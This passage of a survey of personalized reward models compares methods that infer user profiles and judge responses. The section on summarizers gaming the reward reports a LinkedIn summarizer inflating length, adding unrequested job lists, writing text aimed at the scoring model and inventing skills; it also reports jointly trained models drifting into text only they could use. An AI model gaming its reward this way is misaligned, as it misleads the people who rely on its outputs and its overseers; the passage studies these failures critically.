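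The agreement filter also lowers the baseline. Llama 3.3 70B was both one of the five filtering judges and one of the models tested, so its test excluded every pair on which all five judges agreed. Its 56.7% accuracy without personalization is therefore not its accuracy on ordinary conversations. Excluding these pairs also makes the gains from personalization look larger. If personalization adds five points on the remaining pairs and nothing on the excluded ones, it adds less than two points over all the questions that passed the taste filter.

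*Personalized RewardBench* criticizes the benchmark for selecting suitable questions without attaching a profile to each user. In its own test, which defines each user's needs with a rubric, an adapted SynthesizeMe scored 58–62%, at most 1.5 points above a reward model with no user information. However, that test has only one question per user, which gives SynthesizeMe very little information about each user.

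### Examples help more than the persona

Ryan and colleagues tested the parts of SynthesizeMe separately, using Llama models as judges. The margins of error were about four points on Chatbot Arena and one point on PRISM.

| Added to the judge's prompt | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
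| Persona, using the 70B model's optimized prompt | 59.2% | – | 55.0% | – |
| Examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Persona and examples, using the 70B model's optimized prompt | 61.6% | – | 55.2% | – |

Llama 70B was no more accurate with the persona alone than with neither the persona nor the examples. The examples alone improved its accuracy, and adding the persona to them didn't help further. Smaller models benefited from a better prompt for writing personas. With the persona, the 8B judge's accuracy rose by one to two points on each dataset, and a 3B judge's rose from 50.9% to 54.8% on Chatbot Arena, though the 3B judge had scored 54.2% without a persona.

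The persona helped most with the 8B judge on Chatbot Arena, which scored 61.6% with the better persona plus examples and 55.1% with examples alone. On PRISM, where the margins are much smaller, the same two setups differed by 0.3 points.

Examples may work better than descriptions because they keep details that a summary leaves out. But they can also improve predictions without the model learning what the user likes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* reports that in reward models trained to read past comparisons, reversing the "chosen" and "rejected" labels left 86% of initially correct predictions unchanged. Including the comparisons still raised one model's training accuracy on UltraFeedback-P-2 from 48% to 97%. The paper suggests that models rely on other cues, such as which questions a user has asked before. Ryan and colleagues' judges were not trained this way and saw explanations with many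 of the examples, so the result may not apply to them.

More past choices improved accuracy on Chatbot Arena. With Llama 70B, each additional comparison between 2 and 15 added about 0.8 points. There was no similar trend on PRISM, perhaps because its users had at most six conversations, so extra comparisons mostly covered the same topics.

The full method also improved 12 of 14 results with Qwen, GPT and Gemini judges by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google trained these models on the public Arena data.

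In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reran SynthesizeMe with Llama 3.3 70B and the newer GPT-OSS-120B as judges. SynthesizeMe raised accuracy by one to two points on PRISM and by at most half a point on Chatbot Arena. They also had five language models simply summarize each user's history. On PRISM, these summaries did about as well as SynthesizeMe. On Chatbot Arena, they lowered accuracy in nine of ten cases, though mostly by less than the margin of error.

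Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of SynthesizeMe and a similar text-based method dropped by 14 to 18 points when a new conversation differed from the user's past ones. Much of what the descriptions capture seems tied to the topics the user had already discussed, even though a description like "likes concise answers" applies to any question and should have an advantage over examples when the topic changes.

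SynthesizeMe did even worse on a task less like chat. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used it to pick the best of 64 candidate texts for users of Amazon, Yelp and Google, and scored each text by its overlap with a reference text. SynthesizeMe achieved 1–2% of the possible improvement over random selection, and a judge without the persona did at least as well. However, overlap with a reference text is a crude measure of what a user would prefer.

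### Whether the descriptions fit their users

A persona could describe someone accurately and still not help a judge. PRISM allows a separate check of accuracy because its participants also stated what they wanted from an AI model. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read a persona and one of these statements and decide whether the two were a strong match.

Personas written by Llama 70B matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time, compared with 46–47% for random pairings. The difference is statistically significant but small. If half the pairings were correct and half were random, only about 55% of those judged to match would be correct. The match rate was 50.2% for the 8B model and 26.5% for the 3B model.

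The high rate for random pairings suggests that most personas are vague enough to fit almost anyone. For example, Llama 3B describes the PRISM user with the recipes and the television series as someone who values helpful and informative responses, and Llama 70B describes someone who values "helpfulness, informativeness, and engagement". Where the personas are specific, they can disagree, even when they are based on the same choices. Llama 8B describes this user as preferring "practicality and usefulness over elaborate or overly detailed responses", while Llama 70B describes the user as enjoying "detailed and practical information".

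Vague descriptions also occur outside SynthesizeMe. *CUPID* (2025), a benchmark for inferring a user's preferences from eight earlier chat sessions, reports that no model scored above 60% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and invented preferences. Many of the inferred preferences were relevant but too broad. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo could largely recover the profiles of the synthetic RPR users from 32 clear-cut choices.

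One advantage of a written description is that any language model can read it. Ryan and colleagues built complete SynthesizeMe prompts with one model and gave them to another. The model making the predictions mattered most, and prompts transferred well between models larger than 3B. GPT-4o-mini was the best judge and improved even with prompts from Llama 3B. A developer could therefore pay for a large model to write the prompt once and use a cheaper one for scoring. But the prompts include examples of the user's choices, so these results don't show how well the personas transfer on their own.

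### Value profiles and what they lose

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about a person's choices is preserved in a description inferred from them. The encoder, a prompted language model, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, which describes values that would explain those ratings. The decoder, a 9B Gemma 2 model, reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating.

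They trained only the decoder, on ratings withheld from the encoder, and tested it on held-out users. They left the encoder untrained partly to keep the profiles readable. Training both together could turn the profiles into a code that the decoder could use but people couldn't read.

To measure the usable information in a representation z, such as a profile, they trained one decoder with z and another without it, then compared the losses on new data:

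I(z) = loss without z − loss with z.

In the earlier example of users who like detail or brevity, knowing the group lowered the loss from 0.685 to 0.475, so that information scores 0.21. The score depends on the decoder, and a fact the decoder can't use scores zero. A profile can't contain more information about a user than the ratings it came from, but it could score higher than the ratings if it made that information easier to use.

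In practice, it generally scored lower. On the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in the raw ratings. If a profile kept exactly 70% in the earlier example, the loss would be 0.538. Profiles from smaller Gemma encoders improved predictions significantly on only three of the four datasets.

The 70% figure doesn't transfer directly to reward models. The four datasets cover US political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. The moral judgments dataset has no human raters, and each written value, right or duty is treated as a rater instead. In the other three, the average person gave about 40 to 400 ratings, depending on the dataset. Sorensen and colleagues also tried PRISM, the only dataset with preferences between chatbot responses, but it had about six ratings per person and the results were too noisy for confident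 comparisons.

To check whether the decoder used profiles sensibly, Sorensen and colleagues picked pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions and had Gemini match each profile to its predictions. For "Choosing not to get a vaccine", the decoder gave "moral" a 92% chance when the profile stressed individual liberty and "immoral" a 94% chance when it stressed the collective good. Gemini matched about 90–96% of pairs correctly on five datasets and 80% on PRISM. Random guessing would match 50%.

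The test was easy because it used the most different profiles available. It also can't show that a profile accurately describes the person. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own.

### Inferred descriptions and demographics

Demographics are easier to collect than a history of choices, but they usually predict less. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics added little usable information except on the US opinion survey, where they included political affiliation. Value profiles were more informative on four of the five datasets that had demographics, and combining the two was generally best.

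Value profiles come from the person's own ratings on the same kind of question, which gives them an advantage over demographics when people's disagreements don't follow demographic lines. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into clusters that shared a profile. On the opinion survey, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the encoder wasn't given anyone's affiliation. On the toxicity data, just two profiles, one tolerant of offensive language and one sensitive to it, kept 60% of the usable information. When they used four profiles, the clusters cut across every demographic group.

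Ryan and colleagues also conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics, citing a gap of 3.9 points on PRISM with Llama 70B. But the higher score, 57.8%, came from examples without a persona. The persona alone scored 53.8%, about the same as demographics at 53.9%. With the 8B judge, the better persona led demographics by about one point. With the 3B judge, demographics scored 55.0% and beat every version of SynthesizeMe. These results are good evidence that a user's choices are more useful than their demographics, at least to a large model, but not good evidence that a description inferred from those choices is more useful than demographics.

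Other studies differ on how much demographics add. *ExpertIVS* (2026) had language models simulate people retaking the World Values Survey from written accounts of their values. Removing demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%, but the accounts already gave direct evidence about the answers. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on social situations from what they had revealed about themselves. Demographics predicted the verdicts better than any other kind of self-disclosure, but five of the user's past comments, chosen for their similarity to the new case, did better than all the categories. Including many or all of the user's posts made predictions worse.

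## Training the model that writes the description

A fluent, accurate description of a user can still be useless to a reward model if it would fit almost anyone, as many of the SynthesizeMe personas would. One remedy is to train the model that writes the description, rewarding it when another model can use the description to predict the user's choices.

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) compared this reward with the more obvious one of grading the summaries themselves, using the histories of people who had rated films, books or local businesses. One summarizer earned a reward when a frozen language model read its summary and picked the person's next item out of four. The other earned its reward from a language model that graded summaries for qualities such as coherence, accuracy and coverage. The frozen model predicted the next item 22% better with summaries trained for prediction than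 with those trained for good grades, and 13% better than with summaries from the untrained model. Training for good grades therefore seems to have made the summaries slightly worse for prediction.

### How PLUS works

PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), the method of Nam and colleagues, applies the same idea to reward models. The summarizer, a 3B model, reads a context c made up of two to four of the user's past comparisons and writes a summary z, which the prompt asks it to keep under 50 words. A reward model of 0.5B or 3B parameters then reads z along with each response. Both models minimize the same loss:

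L = −E[log σ(r(x, y chosen | z) − r(x, y rejected | z))], with z sampled from the summarizer given c.

This is the usual pair loss, averaged over the summaries the summarizer might write. Ordinary gradient descent works for the reward model. It doesn't work for the summarizer, because a summary is a series of sampled words and the gradient can't pass back through the sampling. Nam and colleagues use reinforcement learning for that half. Each round of training has five steps:

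1. The summarizer reads the past comparisons of a batch of users and writes a summary for each.
2. The reward model reads each summary and scores two responses from another of that user's comparisons.
3. The summarizer receives log σ(r chosen − r rejected) as its reward, once the summary is complete.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the summarizer.
5. The reward model trains on the pairs with the summaries as input.

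Suppose a summary produces a score gap of 1.5 in favor of the response the user chose. Its reward is log 0.82, or −0.20. A vague summary that leaves the two scores equal gets −0.69, and a summary that favors the other response by 1.5 gets −1.70. The summarizer isn't given the new pair, so it can't get a good reward by stating which response the user chose.

PPO makes the words of a summary more likely if the summary did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. A second network, the critic, predicts how well the summary will do. PPO also limits each update. Once a word's probability has risen by 20%, raising it further in that round doesn't improve the objective. A separate penalty helps keep the summarizer close to the language model it started as, which helps keep the summaries readable.

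The two models have to learn together because each provides the other's training signal. If summaries are vague, the reward model learns to ignore them, and then every summary earns the same reward and the summarizer has nothing to learn from. Training the models in turn lets the reward model learn to use slightly informative summaries, after which better summaries earn higher rewards. The reward for a given summary therefore keeps changing, and Nam and colleagues chose PPO partly because it handles changing rewards well.

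In this version of the Pets data, half the users prefer sentences about dogs and half prefer sentences about cats, so the summarizer has to learn to mention which animal a user prefers. One summary from the untrained model describes a user who "prefers short, factual information and tends to reject detailed anecdotes". This may fit the three examples the model saw, but it doesn't help predict whether the user prefers a sentence about dogs or one about cats. A summary from the trained model describes a user "interested in information about cat behavior and properties", with no interest in dogs. Such failures were rare even before training, when the reward model already reached 96.2% accuracy. Training the summarizer raised this to 99.8%.

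### Which model needs the training

The UltraFeedback datasets leave more room for improvement. Nam and colleagues trained the summarizer and the reward model separately and together, and also tried summaries from GPT-4o. Every model in the results below is a Qwen model except GPT-4o.

| Source of the description | Reward model | P-2 | P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | Trained 3B | 58.8% | 56.3% |
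| Trained 3B summarizer | Frozen 3B | 42.2% | 53.5% |
| Untrained 3B summarizer | Trained 3B | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | Trained 3B | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| Trained 3B summarizer | Trained 0.5B | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| Trained 3B summarizer | Trained 3B | 69.9% | 62.5% |
| True description | Trained 0.5B | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| True description | Trained 3B | 69.0% | 73.1% |

On P-2, where one user wants helpfulness and the other honesty, GPT-4o's summaries added almost nothing to the pooled model. A trained 3B summarizer added about ten points, even with a much smaller reward model. GPT-4o can presumably describe honesty in a response well, but nobody told it to look for honesty, which PLUS learned to do from the rewards.

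A hint in the prompt might have taught GPT-4o the same thing without training. Nam and colleagues told PLUS's summarizer that users typically care about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, which raised PLUS's accuracy by about a point on each dataset, but they didn't report GPT-4o's results with the hint. On P-4, the difference between PLUS and GPT-4o was within sampling error anyway, at 61.8% against 60.8% on 2,000 test pairs with the 0.5B reward model.

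Training only the summarizer failed, with accuracy between 42% and 54% across frozen reward models of three sizes. This is limited evidence for joint training, because the frozen models may have had no preference training. A language model with a new scoring layer gives arbitrary scores until it is trained on preferences, and no summary could fix that. A fairer test would first train a reward model to use summaries, then freeze it and train the summarizer.

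On P-2, PLUS did as well as a reward model given the user's true description, so better summaries would not help much. The 31% of pairs that both get wrong are failures of the reward model, which is given the user's preference for honesty but can't predict which response UltraFeedback rates as more honest. These failures are preference error in the earlier bound.

On P-4, the bottleneck is inferring the description. Giving the 0.5B reward model the true description improved it by 18.7 points over the pooled model, and PLUS achieved about half of that gain. With the 3B reward model, PLUS achieved 37% of the gain from the true description.

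The history contains less information about a P-4 user than about a P-2 user, so the summarizer may not be the problem. The two P-2 users disagree on every pair, so a single past choice identifies the user if the summarizer can tell which response is more honest. On P-4, different users can make the same choice. Two comparisons can distinguish at most four types of user, but a user could care about any of the 15 non-empty subsets of four attributes. A longer history might close part of the gap without better training.

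### Histories without labels

Most chatbot users never compare two responses, so Nam and colleagues removed the rejected responses from the history and presented the chosen ones as ordinary past conversations. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.3% on P-2 and rose from 61.8% to 62.5% on P-4, but both changes are within sampling error.

However, the user had picked every response in those conversations over an alternative. A real chat log also contains answers the user disliked, and doesn't label them. So the experiment shows that the summarizer doesn't need rejected responses, but not that it can learn from a raw log. Real logs have one advantage over these simulated ones, because people's follow-up messages often show whether an answer suited them.

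### Giving the summaries to GPT-4o

Nam and colleagues also tried the summaries on models that had played no part in the training. They had GPT-4o answer questions from PRISM participants whom PLUS had not trained on, once with the participant's summary and once without it. The answers written with a summary won 72% of the comparisons. With GPT-4.1 they won 69%. (The number of questions is unclear: the main text describes two for each of 308 people, while the appendix gives 906.)

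The summaries clearly changed the answers. When one participant asked whether Jesus is the Son of God, GPT-4o's default answer gave the Christian view. The participant's summary described someone who liked balanced responses and disliked definitive statements on uncertain matters, and the new answer added the views of Judaism and Islam. Another summary, which mentioned a preference for practical suggestions, cut an answer from 166 words to 56. Some changes were clumsier, such as an answer about the appeal of cats which suggested that their autonomy might "resonate with your appreciation for independence".

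Whether the participants would have liked these answers better is another matter, because none of them saw the answers. The judge was a reward model that read each participant's importance ratings from the PRISM survey. Nam and colleagues call it an oracle, but it predicted only 62.3% of held-out participants' actual choices, slightly fewer than the pooled model's 62.9%. (PLUS's own reward model did worse still on these participants, at 59.7%, although on new conversations with familiar participants it beat the pooled model by 62.9% to 59.8%.)

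If the judge's errors were random and it got 62.3% of comparisons right, it would report a win rate of only 62.3% even if every participant preferred the personalized answer. For the win rate to reach 72%, either these pairs must be easier to judge than PRISM's own, or the judge must systematically favor something the summaries add, such as detail or a mention of several viewpoints. Such a bias would inflate the win rate without making the answers more satisfying to users.

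A better test is whether the summaries help predict participants' actual choices. Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to predict which of two PRISM responses a person had preferred. For new participants, the summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, still below the 74.4% that GPT-4.1 reached with or without it. For other conversations with participants from the training set, the summaries raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points for GPT-4o and by about three for GPT-4.1.

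Even these gains may not come from personalization. Many of the PRISM summaries describe a preference for detailed, factual or balanced answers, including one in which preferences "lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity". Such a summary could help a judge by describing what people generally like. Giving the judge another user's summary would show how much of the gain remains. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into training. Its method selects records from a user's history instead of summarizing it, and gives extra credit to a record that helps more than comparable records from other users.

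### Training summaries for a response generator

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train the summarizer for a response generator from the start. They don't need a separate reward model, because they use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that computes a reward from the generator's own probabilities:

r(x, y | z) = β log [π(y | x, z) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the generator with the summary in its prompt, π_ref is a fixed reference model without it, and β is a scaling constant. A response has a high reward if the summary makes the generator more likely to write it. Chen and colleagues use this reward in the usual pair loss, and the summarizer's reward is again the log-likelihood of the user's choice. They replace PPO's critic by sampling eight summaries for the same user and comparing each summary's reward with the group average.

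They show that the loss splits into three parts:

loss = generator error + H(choice | x) − I(choice; z | x).

The second term is the uncertainty about the user's choice given only the question, and training cannot change it. The third is the information the summary adds, much like the usable information in a value profile. A statement that fits every user adds no information, even if it is true.

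The first stage of training updates the summarizer while the generator stays frozen, and an optional second stage trains the generator on the finished summaries. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B for both models and tested them on ELIX, a set of scientific questions from simulated users at five levels of education, from a child to an expert. The summarizer received four past comparisons per user. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the summary shifts the generator's probabilities toward the preferred response, so having no summary counts as 50%.

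Trained summaries averaged 53 tokens and reached 71.5%, compared with 55.6% for untrained summaries, which averaged 536 tokens, and 56.1% for all the raw comparisons, which took up 3,175 tokens. Untrained summaries of 79 tokens scored 55.8%, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement. One untrained summary reversed the user's preference, describing a child in elementary school as preferring "formal and structured language", whereas the trained summary specified simple definitions and an informal tone.

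Five types of user are easy to tell apart, and the trained summarizer may have learned little more than five stock descriptions. Training helped less when users were more varied. On Roleplay, where each simulated user has a detailed persona, it raised accuracy only from 53.3% to 54.8%. On AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, the trained summarizer's descriptions based on past choices alone scored 50.2%, no better than using no description. This last setting is the most similar to using a reward model with real users.

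The summaries also worked with models that took no part in the training. Chen and colleagues gave them to eight other generators, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o, which was given the user's true persona, then judged the answers against each generator's default ones. On ELIX, answers based on trained summaries won 71% of the time on average, compared with 56% for untrained summaries and 64% for summaries from a 90B Llama model. Raw comparisons averaged 63%, but some of the stronger models did better with them than with the summaries. DeepSeek-R1 won 79% with the raw comparisons and 71% with the trained summary. On Roleplay, the average for trained summaries was 53%, and Claude 4 Sonnet won 38%, so the summary made its answers worse.

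POPI's results complicate the case for training both models together. Its summarizer improved a great deal with a frozen generator, presumably because an ordinary chat model can already use a description, while an untrained reward model can't. Chen and colleagues also tried training the two alternately, as PLUS does, using 1B models. The summaries grew from 223 tokens to an average of 2,048, which looks like the maximum length. They worked about as well as before with the generator that had been trained alongside the summarizer. With the original generator, however, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 57.8% and the win rate from 53% to 17%. The training had apparently produced a form of text that only those two models could use.

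PLUS is partly protected against this because it asks for fewer than 50 words and penalizes drift, and GPT-4o could evidently still use its summaries. But freezing the partner also has a drawback. On most AlignX tests, a generator trained on the raw history beat one trained on POPI's summaries, by 74.6% to 71.1% on the mixed test set. Chen and colleagues suspect that the summarizer drops details that the frozen generator can't use but a trained one could.

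### Summaries that have to last

PLUS and POPI both write a summary from a fixed history, but a real user's history keeps growing. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, train an 8B model to update an old summary from new choices without rereading everything. The immediate reward r is the probability that another model assigns to the user's actual choice after reading the summary. An early summary also gets credit for the updates written from it:

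R(early) = r(early) + γ × average reward of the updates,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If an early summary earns 0.6 itself, its updates average 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the total is 1.0. Without the second term, the model could do well by keeping only what helps with the next choice and discarding a preference that matters later.

They also drop training cases where anyone could predict the user's choice or nobody could, because neither kind teaches the summarizer anything about the user. Among the remaining cases, they favor those where a model trained to predict choices from the history does much better than an untrained one. The finished model averaged 75.1% over nine benchmarks of recommendation and personalized responses, 4.2 points above the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

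A summary that covers everything will contain a lot that is irrelevant to the question at hand. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trims the summary for each type of task without training any weights. A language model reads examples where personalization failed and revises a written set of trimming rules, over five rounds. The trimmed profiles kept 23% of the original text and raised scores by 3.8 points on average, improving them in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model. This fits the earlier EVALUESTEER result, in which reward models did far better with only the relevant lines of a profile.

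### When the summarizer games the reward

A summarizer trained on a reward will learn to raise it in ways its designers didn't intend. The clearest examples come from LinkedIn, where Arora, Wu and colleagues trained a 1.7B model to summarize members' profiles and job searches (*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A larger frozen model read each summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job, and the summarizer received a reward when the prediction was right.

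The first problem was summary length, which grew so fast that the researchers stopped the run early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but didn't stop it, so they added a penalty of 0.00001 × (length − 150)² for summaries over 150 tokens. A summary of 250 tokens loses 0.1, and one of 466 tokens loses 1, which is the whole reward for a correct yes-or-no prediction. Length then settled at around 150 tokens.

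The summarizer also began to add a new paragraph with a ranked list of jobs that the member might like. No one had asked for these lists, and the member's data didn't always support them, so Arora and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph. They note that the lists might be useful, but that checking them for every member would be impractical.

The worst gaming came from a reward based on the frozen model's confidence. The reward was log p(yes) − log p(no) for a job the member applied for, and the negative of that for any other job. One summary described the member as "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields and called the relevance score "extremely high". It was addressed to the model making the prediction and contained little about the person. Arora and colleagues think this reward favored whatever made the prediction more confident over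 subtler facts.

Capping the reward at +6 and −4 to keep training stable may have made this worse. Members had applied for half the jobs in the data, so a summary that made the frozen model predict "yes" with certainty every time would earn +6 on half the jobs and −4 on the rest, for an average of +1. An honest summary that left the model giving "yes" and "no" equal probability would earn 0. With the simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, always predicting "yes" is no better than guessing.

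In PLUS, claiming that the user would love any answer doesn't help the summarizer, because the reward model compares two responses and the claim cancels out. But the summarizer can still earn reward by describing what most people like, if that helps the reward model pick the generally better response. The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent this, since the starting model already writes such descriptions.

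A description can also earn a reward for prediction without being true. When a profile listed only a current role and education, the LinkedIn summarizer credited the member with leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office skills. Arora and colleagues treat this as a benefit because plausible guesses help when data are scarce. They may be right for predicting job applications, and the simple yes-or-no version of the reward produced summaries that improved LinkedIn's click predictions more than the full text did. But members who read those summaries would find skills they had never claimed.

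## Judges that reason from a profile before scoring

Even an accurate profile rarely determines on its own which response a user would prefer. Someone who likes short answers may still want a full explanation of a diagnosis. A scalar reward model has to infer what the user would want from a particular request in the same forward pass that produces the score. A generative judge reads the profile, writes out what the user would want from the request, turns that into criteria and scores the responses against them.

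Writing out its reasoning before scoring gives the model more computation for each comparison. It also lets a developer read the model's stated reasons for preferring a response, though these may not be what decided the score. The extra writing slows scoring, and the delay adds up in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every answer sampled.

Evidence on whether the reasoning improves accuracy is mixed. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that reasoning reward models consistently predict personal preferences better than non-reasoning generative ones of similar size. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave four general-purpose models a user's profile and asked which of two responses the user had preferred. Higher thinking effort lowered accuracy by three to four points for three of the models, but raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's from 59.4% to 64.0%. Their best judge, which they fine-tuned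 on users' choices, reached 81.9% without writing any reasoning.

### How P-GenRM turns a history into a scoring scheme

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason in a fixed order from the user's history. The model receives a new question, the candidate responses, three of the user's past comparisons and any preferences the user has stated. It first writes a persona for the current situation, then a list of weighted criteria, and finally a score for each response.

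They show two of these schemes for one PRISM user. When the user asked for music recommendations, the scheme gave 30 points to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy, 15 to clear writing and a combined 35 to four other criteria. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, helpfulness got 30 points, factual accuracy 25, clear writing 20 and a new criterion, philosophical engagement, 15.

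The schemes differ less than this suggests. The same three criteria come first in both and account for 65 of the 100 points in one and 75 in the other, and almost all PRISM participants rate these qualities highly. The reasoning is also inconsistent. According to the second analysis, the user's weight on values "jumps to 30" for ethical topics, but its scheme gives values 5 points, half as many as the music scheme does.

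Training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI's o3 writes analyses from users' histories and stated preferences. Zhang and colleagues filter them, and a Llama model learns to write the same kind of text.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model now has to infer the user's stated preferences from a few past choices. Its reward is 0.5 × coverage + 1 × correctness. Coverage is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the analysis reflects the stated preferences. Correctness is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise.
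3. **Harder pairs.** The share of difficult comparisons rises gradually, and the coverage term is dropped.

An analysis earns 1 if it picks the right response without covering any stated preference, and 0.5 if it covers them all but picks the wrong response. Chatbot Arena users stated no preferences, so a language model guesses them from the history.

On Chatbot Arena, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.8% after imitation, 71.1% after reinforcement learning and 72.7% after training on the harder pairs. On PRISM, it rose from 52.0% to 57.1%, 63.8% and 65.3% after the same three stages. Rewarding coverage alone produced more than half of the second stage's improvement on both datasets, so learning to infer what users say they want also helped the model predict their choices.

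### Averaging several readings of the same user

A single analysis of three choices may produce a wrong description of the user's preferences. A generative judge can reduce this risk by writing several analyses and averaging their scores. P-GenRM also uses data from similar users, as a recommendation system does.

To find similar users, Zhang and colleagues convert the written analyses into vectors and sort them into 50 clusters. Each cluster has a center, called a prototype, which they adjust so that it helps separate the responses its members chose from those they rejected. At test time, the system assigns the user to the nearest prototype and selects the n most similar users. It scores each response m times from the user's own history and once from each similar user's history:

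score = (1/m) Σ own scores + (1/n) Σ similar users' scores.

The two averages count equally, so the similar users together have as much influence as the user.

| Scoring schemes (8B model) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 from the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the user, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from the user, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
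| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The best combination scores 3.0 points higher on average than the single scheme. Averaging 32 schemes from the user's own history, without similar users, does almost as well, so similar users mainly reduce the number of schemes needed from 32 to 24. Using 16 similar users removed the gain, presumably because the additional users were less similar.

Scoring the Chatbot Arena test set on eight GPUs took 14 minutes with one scheme and 23 minutes with 24 schemes. The schemes run in parallel and share one reading of the prompt, so elapsed time understates the extra computation. The model still writes about 24 times as much text.

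### How much P-GenRM gains

| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no user information | 56.4% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Untrained judge, prompted to follow P-GenRM's steps | 62.2% | 65.6% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
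| P-GenRM, one scheme | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31%, which matches P-GenRM's lead, in percentage points, over the fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe. The leads on Chatbot Arena are 2.9 and 1.4 points, but each score has a standard error of about two points, so these leads could be due to chance. The leads on PRISM are stronger evidence because they are about 2.5 points, with standard errors below one point.

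Training on people's choices mattered more than having information about the user. The pooled model beat every untrained judge in the table, and P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 2.1 to 5.5 points.

Some of P-GenRM's lead on PRISM may come from better information rather than better reasoning. The two schemes described above cite what the user wrote in the PRISM survey, which SynthesizeMe doesn't use. If P-GenRM also had the survey answers during testing, the comparison was unequal.

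P-GenRM's score on Chatbot Arena also rose with the number of past comparisons it used, from 59.8% with one to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, but a fourth brought no further gain (72.5%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that it takes at least three choices to check whether a preference is consistent.

The researchers used LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions from online forums, to test how well the reward models transferred to new users. Each reward model ranked six language models by the quality of their answers, and they compared this ranking with one based on each asker's actual needs. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the far larger Qwen3-235B. With six models to rank, the smallest possible change in this correlation is 0.057. P-GenRM was one such step ahead in two subject areas and one step behind in the third, so the results don't show a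 reliable difference.

### Writing criteria for images and personal writing

The same approach works for images, where people often can't put their tastes into words. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) describes PIGReward, which uses two 7B vision-language models. The first looks at pairs of images the user has already judged and writes a reason for each choice. The second reads these reasons, names the qualities this user seems to care about, scores two new images on each quality and adds up the scores.

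Lee and colleagues trained the first model to prefer explanations of the actual choice over explanations of the opposite choice. They trained the second on about 4,000 examples written by GPT-4o, after removing those that picked the wrong image.

The PIGReward team also built PIGBench, a test that records how 75 people ranked images made from deliberately vague prompts. PIGReward predicted 84.9% of their choices, compared with 67.9% for the best model without user information and 64.2% for GPT-4o with the user's past choices. The percentages imply only about 106 test pairs, but the 17-point lead is too large to be chance alone. On Pick-a-Pic, a larger public dataset, PIGReward scored 63.8%, compared with 61.5% for the untrained 7B model given the same past choices.

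*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PARL, which applies the idea to people's own writing. A model proposes criteria from a user's past texts and discards those that the texts don't consistently meet. This check alone would keep "uses correct grammar" for almost everyone, so PARL also rewards the model when its criteria score the user's real text above imitations by personalized language models. The resulting criteria describe how the user writes, which may differ from what the user likes to read.

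### When the profile is too thin

Reasoning doesn't help a judge if the profile contains nothing relevant. For example, a judge can infer little about which drinks someone likes from knowing that they are a doctor. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this lack of relevant information persona sparsity. They gave language models real people's profiles and asked which of two responses each person had preferred or written.

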